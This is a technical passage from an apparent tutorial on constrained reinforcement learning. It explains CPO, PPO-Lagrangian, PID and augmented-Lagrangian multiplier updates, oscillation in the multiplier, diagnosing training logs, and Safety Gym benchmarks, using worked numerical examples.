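Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO replaces the curves with simpler ones. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, let g and b be the gradients of predicted reward and predicted cost, and let c = J_C(π_k) − d be the current violation, which is negative when the policy is within its limit. The KL divergence and its first derivatives are zero at the current policy, so its leading term is quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives known as the Fisher information matrix. The problem becomes

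maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Its solution has the form x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/μ, where ν is a multiplier for the cost limit and μ is one for the trust region. A network may have thousands of parameters, but the dual problem has only these two unknowns, plus one more for each further cost limit. With a single limit there is a formula. Let q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the best step for reward alone already respects the limit, then ν = 0 and μ = √(q/2δ). Otherwise

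μ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and ν = (r + μc)/s.

The paper's appendix writes the trust region without the factor ½, so it has δ where these formulas have 2δ.

A network with two parameters shows what the formulas do. Let H be the identity matrix, g = (0.6, 0.8), b = (10, 0) and δ = 0.005, so that no step may be longer than 0.1. Only the first parameter affects the cost. With a limit of 25, the step depends on the current cost as follows:

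| Current cost | Step x | ν | Predicted cost | Predicted gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | (0.060, 0.080) | 0 | 20.6 | 0.100 |
| 24.7 | (0.030, 0.095) | 0.035 | 25.0 | 0.094 |
| 25.5 | (−0.050, 0.087) | 0.106 | 25.0 | 0.039 |
| 26.5 | (−0.100, 0) | none | 25.5 | −0.060 |

When the current cost is 20, the limit doesn't affect the step, which follows the reward gradient. At 24.7, the same step would raise the cost to 25.3, exceeding the limit, so CPO changes the first parameter less and the second one more, with little loss of reward. At 25.5, CPO has to reduce the cost, and ν triples immediately.

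When the cost is 26.5, no step in the trust region can bring it down to 25, because the largest possible reduction is 1. The formula for μ then has a negative number under the square root. CPO switches to a recovery step, x = −√(2δ/s)·H⁻¹b, which reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows and ignores reward. Achiam and colleagues justify this choice by noting that the ordinary solution approaches the same direction as the set of acceptable steps shrinks to zero.

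The linear and quadratic approximations may be inaccurate even for a short step, so CPO runs a backtracking line search on every proposed step. It repeatedly multiplies the step by a fraction, such as one half, until the predicted cost and the KL divergence, computed without the approximations, satisfy their conditions. After a recovery step, the cost limit may still be out of reach, so the search should require only a lower predicted cost. The search reuses the old batch and never runs the new policy, so it can shorten a step that is too long but can't detect errors in the cost critic.

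### What the guarantee covers

The paper offers near-satisfaction of the limit at every iteration. In exact terms, if π_{k+1} solves the trust-region problem, its cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)².

This follows from the earlier bound, with the KL limit δ converted into a limit on D_TV. It assumes that the update uses the true expected cost of π_k and the true cost advantages, finds an exact solution, and keeps the average KL divergence below δ. It also assumes that a solution exists, so it does not cover recovery steps. The matching guarantee on reward further requires that the current policy already satisfies the cost limit. Otherwise, leaving the policy unchanged is not a permitted step, and the reward may have to fall.

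Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, which makes the second term, the permitted violation, about 5,600ε_C. For a yes/no cost at this γ, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so every policy satisfies the bound once ε_C exceeds 0.036. ε_C reaches 0.05 if, in a single state, the new policy moves 5% of its probability from an action of average cost to one with a cost advantage of 1. At these settings, the theorem explains why small steps are safer but does not certify any particular step. In practice, CPO stays near its limit because its predictions are accurate.

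Those predictions can be wrong because the batch gives only an estimate of J_C and of both gradients, the critic's errors enter the advantages, and the cost may curve upwards along the step. Achiam and colleagues report that, on the robots with more joints, setting the cost critic's GAE parameter κ to 1 led to large overestimates of the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. A κ of 0.5 solved the problem, and 0.92 worked nearly as well. If b = (10, 0) in the two-parameter example were an overestimate and the true value were (5, 0), the correction from 25.5 would remove only half of the excess.

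"Constrained Policy Optimization" also tightened the constraint to leave a further margin. In most tasks, a small network learned to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, up to 20, and CPO added that probability to the cost. The added term also gives a signal before a violation happens, which makes a sparse cost smoother. With it, the true cost almost never exceeded the limit. Most of the paper's learning curves, however, show the tightened cost tracking the limit, because that is what CPO constrained.

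### How the two methods differ in use

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes CPO as a trust-region method that calculates a penalty coefficient from scratch at each update. CPO's step follows g − νb and PPO-Lagrangian's follows g − λb, so both improve reward minus a weighted cost. (CPO also multiplies by H⁻¹, which measures distance by the change in behaviour rather than in parameters.) But ν depends only on the current batch, while λ is a running total of past violations.

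λ can lag behind the value the current policy needs, leaving it too high or too low. With η = 0.01 and a cost limit of 25, twenty batches at a cost of 30 raise λ by 1. If the cost then settles at 24, λ takes a hundred batches to come back down, and the agent gives up reward in the meantime. A λ that is too low is more dangerous. Achiam and colleagues tested a Lagrangian baseline with the same trust-region steps as CPO, so that only the multiplier differed. One task rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but charged a cost outside a narrower strip. The baseline roughly kept to the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than λ could, and the cost spiked. Starting with a high λ helps little. On a simple point-mass robot, an initial value of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but sharply reduced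 the return, and Achiam and colleagues argue that λ could have fallen again by the time a robot discovers something dangerous and rewarding.

Yet a running total also has advantages. Suppose approximation errors make the cost after every CPO update 0.5 higher than predicted. Each time CPO aims for 25, it reaches 25.5. Under the same bias, λ would keep rising until the measured cost fell to the limit. A total also averages out noise. The running task used 100,000 steps per batch, or 200 episodes. If the standard deviation of an episode's cost is again 20, the mean is still uncertain by about 1.4, which is more than CPO can correct in one step in the two-parameter example. Noise alone could then switch CPO between a full step for reward and a recovery step. The same error moves λ by only 0.014.

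PPO-Lagrangian takes less compute than CPO. It adds only a second critic and a Lagrange multiplier to ordinary PPO, while CPO has to find H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b for every update. The humanoid robot's policy in the CPO paper has about 9,000 parameters, so H has around 81 million entries. Achiam and colleagues avoid inverting H by using the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of H with a vector. But each product takes a pass through the data, and the line search adds more passes. Stooke and colleagues call the line search time-consuming, and Belouadah and colleagues say the same about the Fisher matrix.

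The difference between PPO-Lagrangian and CPO matters more as networks grow. PPO takes gradient steps on random minibatches with standard optimisers, as people already do when training large models. CPO takes one calculated step per batch and depends on the accuracy of that calculation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that CPO's approximations and matrix inversion occasionally lead to inappropriate updates. Achiam and colleagues demonstrated CPO on networks with thousands of parameters, while language models have billions.

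If training begins with a policy that violates the limit, CPO responds sooner than PPO-Lagrangian. Suppose the initial cost is 60 and the limit is 25. In the two-parameter example, CPO would take about 34 recovery steps, each cutting the cost by 1, before its updates used reward again. PPO-Lagrangian, starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.01, gives cost a weight of only 0.35 after the first batch, so it may keep violating the limit for some time while it learns the task. CPO's response is preferable if violations during training do real damage. In a simulator, it can be a disadvantage, because an agent that spends its first updates reducing cost may learn to stand still before it has found any reward.

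CPO has a more principled derivation than Lagrangian methods, but it has not performed better on later tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement, Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO" on that benchmark. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that the benchmark exposed CPO's limits and prompted the move to PID control of the multiplier.

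### Variants of the policy update

Most later methods keep the trust region or the clipped objective and change how the cost limit acts on the step.

*Projection.* *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO, 2020) first takes the best step for reward, then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised cost limit, measuring distance either by KL divergence or directly between parameters. In the two-parameter example, starting at 24.7 gives the step (0.03, 0.08), which gains 0.082 in reward against CPO's 0.094. Starting at 26.5, where CPO finds no acceptable step, PCPO gives (−0.15, 0.08). PCPO always produces an update, though this one lies outside the trust region. CUP (constrained update projection) also improves the policy and then projects it, but Ji and colleagues point out that it uses a first-order optimiser and so relies less on convex approximations.

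First-order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS) solves the trust-region problem for the action probabilities instead of the network's parameters. It multiplies each old probability by exp((A_R − νA_C)/μ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which avoids inverting H. It then fits the network to these new probabilities.

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds a logarithmic penalty that grows without bound as the cost rises toward its limit. Stooke and colleagues object that such methods give slightly suboptimal solutions, need a tuned barrier strength and typically assume that the policy starts within the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; also abbreviated PCPO) removes the need to start within the limit by continuing the barrier as a straight line from just below it. With the parameter τ set to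 10, the implied multiplier is 0.1 when the predicted cost is 1 below the limit, 1 when it is 0.1 below, and 10 from 0.01 below onwards. The method also adds a bonus for exploring near the boundary, which is harder to defend because it depends on the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that sharply raises cost earns as much as one that lowers it equally sharply.

P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization) uses an exact penalty, which applies a fixed weight only to the predicted cost above the limit. This solves the one-state problem in which no ordinary fixed penalty could select a risk rate p of 30%. With a weight of 2, the objective is p − 2·max(0, p − 0.3), which rises until p = 0.3 and then falls. Any weight above the optimal multiplier of 1 gives the same answer, so the designer needs only a lower bound on the weight. Belouadah and colleagues say the weight still needs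 careful tuning in practice.

CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization) switches between objectives instead of using a Lagrange multiplier. It takes a step to increase reward if the estimated cost is within the limit plus a tolerance, and otherwise takes a step to reduce cost. Yang and colleagues warn that this switching can make the training of a network unstable.

*Constraint-sensitive updates.* CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the ordinary λ but adds a temporary amount to it whenever the predicted cost is above the limit. The effective multiplier is

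λ + α·max(0, violation)/(‖b‖² + ϵ),

where α is a strength between 0 and 1 and ϵ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula comes from the shortest step that would return the policy to its limit. Where cost changes steeply with the parameters, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. With α = 1 and a violation of 0.5, the addition is 0.005 if the cost gradient has length 10, and 0.125 if it has length 2. It vanishes as soon as the policy is back within the limit, so the optimal solutions of the constrained problem stay the same. Since the gradient comes from a finite batch, a value near zero would make the correction enormous, and the authors clip and smooth the scaling factor for stability.

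## Updating the multiplier without oscillation or overshoot

CSPO's temporary addition to λ makes up for a delay in the ordinary multiplier update,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

λ is a running total of past violations, so it grows for as long as cost is above the limit, even when cost is already falling fast. It therefore peaks at the moment cost returns to the limit, when it is higher than it needs to be. The surplus pushes cost below the limit, λ falls for as long as cost stays there, and it reaches its lowest point just as cost comes back up.

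Stooke and colleagues point out that the plain update of λ is integral control, in which the output follows the accumulated error. In one of their robot tasks, cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

### A cycle that does not settle

The one-state problem, whose solution is a risk rate of p = 0.3 at λ = 1, is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose each iteration takes one gradient step on the policy and then one on the multiplier:

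p ← clip(p + 0.2(1 − λ), 0, 1), then λ ← max(0, λ + 0.5(p − 0.3)).

Training starts at p = 0.5 and λ = 0. Risk carries no penalty yet, so the first update raises p to 0.7. It also raises λ to 0.2. The left half of the table continues this calculation, and the right half uses a different rule for λ, explained below.

| Update | p, plain rule | λ, plain rule | p, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
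|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 2.09 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 22 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 27 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 1.47 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 37 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Under the plain rule, p reaches 1 at the fourth update. By then λ has just passed 1, so p begins to fall, but p stays above 0.3 until the ninth update, and λ keeps growing until then. When p falls back to 0.3, λ is about 2.1, twice its correct value. This drives p down to 0, where it stays for seven updates while λ decreases.

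Later swings are smaller, because the floor at p = 0 absorbs part of the first one, but they do not die out. The risk rate goes on moving between 0 and 0.6, and λ between 0.53 and 1.47, in a cycle of about 20 updates. (Unlike with simultaneous steps, the swings do not grow, because λ responds to the new p.)

The average of p over a full cycle is 0.3, exactly the limit, because a running sum can return to its old value only if the violations have cancelled out. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, use the same fact to show that the average cost over K updates exceeds the limit by at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). If λ grows more slowly than K, the long-run average cost meets the limit. They add that this neither bounds the number of episodes in violation nor proves that training converges. In the example, the policy takes too much risk in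 half of the updates, and training may stop at any of them.

### A spring without friction

John Platt and Alan Barr explained the swings in 1988 by showing that such updates obey the equation of a weight on a spring. Stooke and colleagues repeat the derivation, which takes three steps. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and t for training time, and treat the updates as continuous. The policy climbs the Lagrangian while λ accumulates the violation:

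dθ/dt = ∇J_R − λ∇J_C and dλ/dt = η(J_C − d).

Differentiate the left equation once more. The two gradients change because θ moves, which brings in their matrices of second derivatives, ∇²J_R and ∇²J_C. The weight on the cost gradient also changes, at the rate dλ/dt:

d²θ/dt² = (∇²J_R − λ∇²J_C)·dθ/dt − (dλ/dt)·∇J_C.

Now replace dλ/dt by η(J_C − d) and move everything to one side:

d²θ/dt² + A·dθ/dt + η(J_C − d)·∇J_C = 0, where A = λ∇²J_C − ∇²J_R.

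The last term on the left is the spring. It pulls the parameters towards the point where cost equals the limit, with a force that grows with the violation. The middle term is friction, and A sets its strength. Platt and Barr proved that the system settles at a solution within the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning that the Lagrangian curves downwards in every direction of θ. (The derivation treats the limit as an equality and ignores the floor on λ.)

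In the one-state problem, reward and cost are both linear in p, so A is zero. Substituting the two step sizes gives d²p/dt² = −0.1(p − 0.3), the equation of a frictionless spring. Its period is 2π/√0.1, or 19.9 updates, which matches the table. A KL penalty would add some curvature. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy at 30%, the friction coefficient near the solution is about 0.05, enough to halve the swings about every 29 updates. A deep network's curvature is unknown and may have the wrong sign, so practical methods add friction through λ.

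### Adding the present violation

The simplest change is to let λ depend on the current violation as well as on the sum. In the one-state problem, take

λ = 0.5·(running sum of p − 0.3) + 2(p − 0.3),

again with a floor at zero. The right half of the table shows the result. After the first update the violation is 0.4, so the new term contributes 0.8 immediately and λ is already 1.0. The risk rate never rises above 0.7. As p falls, the new term shrinks with it, so λ starts to come down at the fifth update, well before p reaches the limit. The risk rate dips to 0.283 and then settles.

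The total excess risk over the first swing falls from 4.2 to 2.1, and later swings are negligible. In the spring equation, the change adds friction of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. For a network, it adds K_P times the outer product of the cost gradient with itself to A, where K_P is the weight on the current violation. This outer product is positive semidefinite. It acts only along directions in which cost changes, so it does not slow learning that leaves cost unchanged.

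The running sum is still necessary. With the current violation alone, λ would be 2(p − 0.3), which reaches the required value of 1 only at p = 0.8, so training would settle there, above the limit of 0.3. Under the combined rule, the sum settles at 2.0 and supplies the whole multiplier, because the current violation is zero once p reaches 0.3.

Too much weight on the current violation can also destabilize the updates. In this example, when K_P is above about 9.75, each correction is larger than the error, so p swings back and forth across the limit by a growing amount with each update.

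### The PID rule

PID control combines the current error (P), its running sum (I) and its rate of change (D, for derivative). Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier. At every iteration the algorithm estimates J_C from the latest episodes and computes

- the violation Δ = J_C − d;
- the running sum I ← max(0, I + Δ);
- the rise in cost D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C);
- the multiplier λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D).

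The gains K_P, K_I and K_D are constants that the designer chooses. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the plain update with learning rate η = K_I.

Suppose the limit is 25, K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. Cost has just risen from 27 to 30, and the running sum of cost minus the limit is 40. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so λ is 1.2. If the next batch has a cost of 24, the terms become −0.1, 0.39 and 0, and λ drops to 0.29. The plain update would have moved λ only from 0.40 to 0.39.

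The derivative part is positive whenever cost rises, even far below the limit, so it responds before any violation. Negative changes count as zero, so this part never rewards or delays a fall in cost. In the spring equation, it acts like extra mass, resisting acceleration and weakening both the spring and the friction. Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

The PID controller's cost measurements were noisy and had to be smoothed. The proportional term used a moving average that kept 95% of its old value at each iteration, so a sudden rise in cost took about 14 iterations to have half its effect. The derivative term compared costs 15 iterations apart. This smoothing brings back some of the delay that PID control removes.

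### Tests in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, OpenAI's suite of simulated robots that move around an arena while avoiding hazards. The four tasks ranged from moving a simple point robot to goals, with a cost limit of 25, to making a four-legged robot with 12 joints press buttons, with a limit of 200. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. Hazards often lay on the way to the goal, so earning reward conflicted with limiting cost. The plain Lagrangian method produced oscillation or a slowly settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

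To measure safety throughout training, they summed how far the average episode cost exceeded the limit at each iteration. Costs below the limit counted as zero, so they could not offset costs above it. They compared this total with the final return for K_P = 0, 0.25 and 1 and for K_I from roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹ in powers of ten, averaging four runs per setting.

Raising K_I under the plain rule made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but also lowered the return. In a closer comparison on the button task, a K_I of 0.1 controlled cost by moving the weight on cost from one extreme to the other between iterations. The agent learned little about its task while cost had nearly all the weight. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady, the return stayed high, and most of the oscillation in cost disappeared.

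The one-state problem behaves the same way. With a multiplier step of 5 instead of 0.5, p stays between 0.1 and 0.5 after the first few updates, but λ rises from 0 to 2 and falls back every six updates.

Adding a proportional term lowered the total violation in all four tasks for every K_I below about 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On the harder four-legged navigation task, it also made possible combinations of high return and low total violation that the integral-only rule could not reach at any K_I. With the proportional term, K_I no longer has to be tuned to within a factor of ten.

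Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on the button task, both with and without a proportional term. In another test, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 midway through training on the point robot. With a derivative term, cost rose towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. This would help someone monitoring the training intervene in time.

Other groups' evidence for PID control is weaker. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with the plain Lagrangian method on eight tasks. Both methods had average final costs within the limits on all eight, but PID had a higher return on only three. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, its return was 15.5, compared with 28.1 for the plain method. Dai and colleagues report that PID shortened the delay in λ and reduced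 the oscillation, but that it is difficult to use in practice because its three sensitive gains take effort to tune. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, say that PID frequently fails to beat the plain update, and Spoor and colleagues' benchmark results are also less favourable to PID than the original ones.

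Gains chosen for one task can fail badly on another. Shmueli and Shperberg used K_P = 1, chosen for simulated robots, in a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers. Cost was the number of soldiers lost, plus any survivors if enemies remained at the end, and the limit was zero. As soon as a battle's cost reached eight, the proportional term alone set λ to 8. The agents learned to avoid combat, nearly every battle ran out of time at full cost, and they won none. The plain update on the same task won 95% of its battles at an average cost of 2.05. A proportional gain sets how much the multiplier rises per unit of violation, so it has to suit the range of costs the task can produce.

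### Keeping the gains valid when rewards change scale

The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the right multiplier 10 times larger, so the same gains take about 10 times as long to reach it. The balance between reward and cost can also shift during a run.

Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, ‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖. The policy then follows

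(1 − u)·∇J_R − u·(‖∇J_R‖/‖∇J_C‖)·∇J_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ).

With this scaling, the reward and cost terms have equal magnitude at λ = 1, whatever their units. λ should also converge to 1. At a solution on the constraint limit, the two terms cancel, so ∇J_R equals the optimal multiplier times ∇J_C, and the ratio of the gradients' lengths is that multiplier. The scaling already includes this ratio, so λ only needs to be 1.

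When rewards on the point robot's goal task were scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three runs differed dramatically without the correction, but their curves for cost, return and λ were nearly identical with it. A version that measured the change in behaviour by KL divergence also worked, but less uniformly.

The correction divides by ‖∇J_C‖, so it amplifies noise when violations become rare and the measured cost gradient is small and mostly noise. Dividing cost advantages by their own standard deviation has the same weakness. A lower bound on ‖∇J_C‖ would reduce the amplification, and so would averaging the ratio over several iterations, which Stooke and colleagues did.

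### Slower multipliers

Convergence proofs, such as the one for RCPO, usually require the multiplier to change slowly. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's step size goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues update their multipliers only once every several policy updates, reasoning that the policy should come close to converging first.

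Reducing the multiplier's step size η from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the one-state problem less safe, even though the plot of λ looks better, with a peak of 1.35 instead of 2.1. With the smaller step, p stays above the limit for 45 updates instead of 8, and the total excess risk rises from 4.2 to 27. In general, if λ starts at zero, the total violation up to its first peak is the height of the peak divided by η. A tenfold smaller η therefore reduces the violation only if the peak falls by more than a factor of ten, and the peak cannot fall below the multiplier the problem requires.

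Shmueli and Shperberg had the same problem on a simulated running robot with a tight cost limit of 5. With their standard step size, λ rose too slowly and the final cost was 3.6 times the limit. A step ten times larger met the limit but earned 25% less reward. Keeping λ fixed at 1 also met the limit, with no loss of reward, so the cost estimates were good enough and the slow multiplier caused the violation. A larger step is one remedy, but starting λ near a plausible value may sacrifice less reward, particularly if training is short.

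### Wind-up, caps and Adam

Controllers that keep a running sum are prone to wind-up, where the sum keeps growing while the system can't respond. This happens when the limit is impossible to meet, or when the agent has not yet learned any behaviour that lowers cost. Once cost falls, λ stays too high until costs below the limit have cancelled the accumulated excess.

Wind-up can also happen in the other direction. If the sum could go below zero, 100 iterations at 5 below the limit would take it from zero to −500, and the agent could then run for 100 iterations at 5 above the limit before the sum became positive again. The PID rule prevents this by keeping the running sum I, as well as λ, from going below zero. An upper cap should also apply to the sum, because if code caps only the final λ, the excess stays in the sum and has to unwind as before.

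A cap works only if it is above the multiplier that the problem requires, which nobody knows in advance. In the one-state problem, an agent with a cap of 0.9 would still take the risk every time. FOCOPS caps its multiplier. When Dai and colleagues tested it on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the cap stopped the oscillation after about 200 epochs, but they judged that it made the limit harder to satisfy. It is safer to set a high cap and treat any run that reaches it as a fault to investigate.

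Implementations often update λ with Adam, the optimiser they already use for the networks. Adam divides a moving average of recent gradients by the typical size of past gradients. The gradient for λ is the violation, so under a steady violation λ rises by about one learning rate per update, whether cost exceeds the limit by 1 or by 100. This restrains wind-up but discards information about how serious the violation is.

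The moving average also adds delay. At the usual setting, it keeps 90% of its old value at each update. If cost is 100 above the limit for 100 updates and then drops to 1 below it, λ keeps rising for another 43 updates. Even 100 updates after the drop, each step down is only about a seventieth of the learning rate, because the large early violations still dominate the divisor. These figures follow from Adam's formula, not from an experiment on agents. Plain gradient steps avoid the extra delay, so replacing Adam for this one variable is the natural first step when λ keeps rising after cost has fallen.

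### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on the violation to the ordinary one. For a problem in which cost must equal the limit, the policy maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (w/2)(J_C − d)²,

where w is the penalty factor. The gradient of the two penalty terms is the cost gradient times λ + w(J_C − d), so the policy behaves as if its multiplier were λ plus w times the current violation. This is a proportional term again. The difference is that PID control fixes λ before the policy update, while the quadratic penalty changes during the update as the predicted cost changes.

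In the one-state problem with w = 2, the quadratic term also breaks the tie at λ = 1. The objective there is 0.3 − (p − 0.3)², which has its only maximum at p = 0.3. If λ starts at 0 and the policy is fully optimised in each round, the first round gives p = 0.8. The usual update for this method, λ ← max(0, λ + w(J_C − d)), then gives λ = 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the second round gives the optimal policy, p = 0.3.

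Augmented proximal policy optimization (APPO), the method of Dai and colleagues, adapts this to a limit that cost may stay below. The effective multiplier is

max(0, λ + w·(predicted cost − d)).

If λ is 1 and w is 0.5, the effective multiplier is 2.5 at a predicted violation of 3, 0.5 when predicted cost is 1 below the limit, and zero at 2 below. The penalty therefore starts before the agent crosses the limit, once predicted cost is within λ/w of it. Dai and colleagues prove that a finite w is enough for the augmented problem to have the same optimal policies as the constrained problem it replaces at each update. Near the solution, the remaining violation is about (λ* − λ)/w, where λ* is the correct multiplier, so the same error in λ causes a smaller violation when w is larger. APPO multiplies w by a constant whenever the measured violation exceeds 1/w.

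In the APPO paper's tests, APPO came closest to the cost limit with the least oscillation and had the highest or nearly the highest return among the methods whose average cost stayed within the limit. Many of the margins are small. On the hardest task, where a car robot presses buttons, APPO's return was 2.2 with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.4, while three other Lagrangian methods had returns between 1.0 and 1.8. The smoother training curves are better evidence for the quadratic term than the returns are.

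PPO-EAL, an exact augmented Lagrangian version of PPO, applies the quadratic penalty only when the cost exceeds the limit, and updates λ less often than APPO, outside the loop of policy updates. Ding and colleagues also add k_d·(J_C − previous J_C) to each change in λ, where k_d is a constant. They call this momentum regulation, but it differs from the momentum in Adam. The differences add up over updates to the current cost minus the initial cost, so the term is equivalent to proportional control as long as λ stays above zero.

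The comparison covered four simulated tasks that limit how often a robot may exceed thresholds such as joint speed. On a four-legged walking robot with three such limits, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-EAL with and without the extra term met all three, while APPO broke two. PPO-EAL with the extra term scored 27.59, 2% more than PPO-Lagrangian's 27.07. The gap was much larger for a robot arm reaching for targets, where PPO-EAL with the term scored 33.69 and PPO-Lagrangian 18.66, but APPO scored 33.76. Over five random seeds on the walking robot, several runs without the extra term exceeded the joint torque limit, while the average of the runs with it met every limit.

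The theory behind PPO-EAL requires a large enough penalty factor, but the experiments used a small one, equal to the multiplier's learning rate. When Ding and colleagues raised it to 50 or 100 times that value, the policy broke some limits again. They suggest that a strong quadratic penalty dominates the policy gradient and amplifies noise. Zhang and colleagues capped the factor for a similar reason. They train a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state, and an overshoot in one state can spread to its neighbours. They found that APPO's remedy alone had only a limited effect on oscillation in this setting.

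### Proofs about the last policy

Several papers prove last-iterate convergence, meaning that the policy and multiplier themselves approach a solution, not only their averages over iterations. Dongsheng Ding and co-workers proved such results for constrained decision problems in 2023. ReLOAD, from the same year, brought the underlying idea of optimistic updates to deep reinforcement learning.

For the predicted gradient that optimistic updates rely on, Li and colleagues first compute a trial policy and a trial multiplier from the latest information. They then go back to the starting point and take the real step, using the gradients at the trial point. A shorter version, common in optimisation, assumes that the last change will repeat itself. For the multiplier this gives

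λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d) + η(J_C − previous J_C)).

Summed over updates, the final term equals η times the current cost plus a constant, so this is proportional control with K_P equal to K_I. In the one-state problem with η = 0.5, it would halve the swings about every 13 updates. Optimistic updates, PID control and augmented Lagrangians have separate derivations, but all damp the cycle by making the penalty depend on the current cost.

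The guarantees rest on assumptions that deep networks don't satisfy. Li and colleagues assume Slater's condition and bounded rewards, which the zero-gap theorem also requires, and that the reference policy gives every possible response some probability. Their exact result also requires the algorithm to find the best policy among all probability distributions at each step. For a neural network, they prove only that training approaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the estimation error and on how well the network can represent the required policies. Zhang and colleagues assume that reward is concave and each constraint convex in the policy, and that every policy update reaches its exact optimum.

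Ding and colleagues' proof for PPO-EAL assumes that the idealised updates can come to rest or circulate only at points that satisfy the constraints and cannot be improved locally. This assumption excludes the persistent cycles that a user wants to rule out, so the proof does not show that they cannot occur. These theorems give good reasons to try the methods, but users still have to check the logs of each training run to see whether cost and λ have settled.

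### Reading the training logs

The most useful plot shows measured cost, the limit, λ and return on the same time axis, with the parts of λ drawn separately if the rule is PID. The table lists likely causes, and changing one setting at a time is best.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ swing with the same period, and λ peaks as cost returns to the limit | The multiplier depends only on the running sum | Add a proportional term or a quadratic penalty |
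| Cost stays above the limit while λ climbs slowly and steadily | The multiplier's step is too small, or λ started too low | Raise K_I or the starting value, and watch the return |
| λ jumps between zero and high values, with cost under control but a low return | K_I or K_P is too high, or the cost estimate is noisy | Lower the gain, smooth the cost, or use more episodes per update |
| λ shoots up in the first updates and the agent stops attempting its task | The proportional gain is too large for this task's range of costs | Scale K_P to the largest likely violation, and cap λ early in training |
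| λ grows without end while cost stays flat | The limit is impossible, or the cost critic misses the actions that cause harm | Check the critic against measured costs, then reconsider the limit |
| λ sits at its cap and cost stays above the limit | The cap is below the multiplier the problem requires | Raise the cap |
| Cost has been far below the limit for some time, but λ is still high or rising | Wind-up, or the moving averages in Adam | Cap the running sum, and use plain gradient steps for λ |
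| Cost and λ are both steady, with cost slightly above the limit | The rule has no running sum, or K_I is close to zero | Restore the running sum |
| Cost overshoots each time the agent learns a new skill | λ rises only after the violation | Add a derivative term, or train with a slightly tighter limit |
| Gains that worked before fail after a change in the reward | The right multiplier has changed scale | Rescale the gains, or use the ratio of gradient lengths |

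## Judging the methods on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

Training logs can show whether a single run has settled, but comparing two methods also requires shared tasks, a common cost limit and agreed metrics. Most published comparisons use one family of simulated robot tasks, yet they disagree about which method is best. Some of the disagreement comes from the methods themselves, but much of it depends on which cost limit the researchers chose, how well they tuned the baselines and how they averaged over runs.

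### Robots, hazards and measures

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym in 2019 and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formulation for safe exploration research. The suite has three robots: Car, the four-legged Doggo, and Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane. They must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. At the release, Packt Hub counted 18 environments, plus nine for testing whether an agent can do the task when safety is ignored. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the usual cost limit is 25 per episode.

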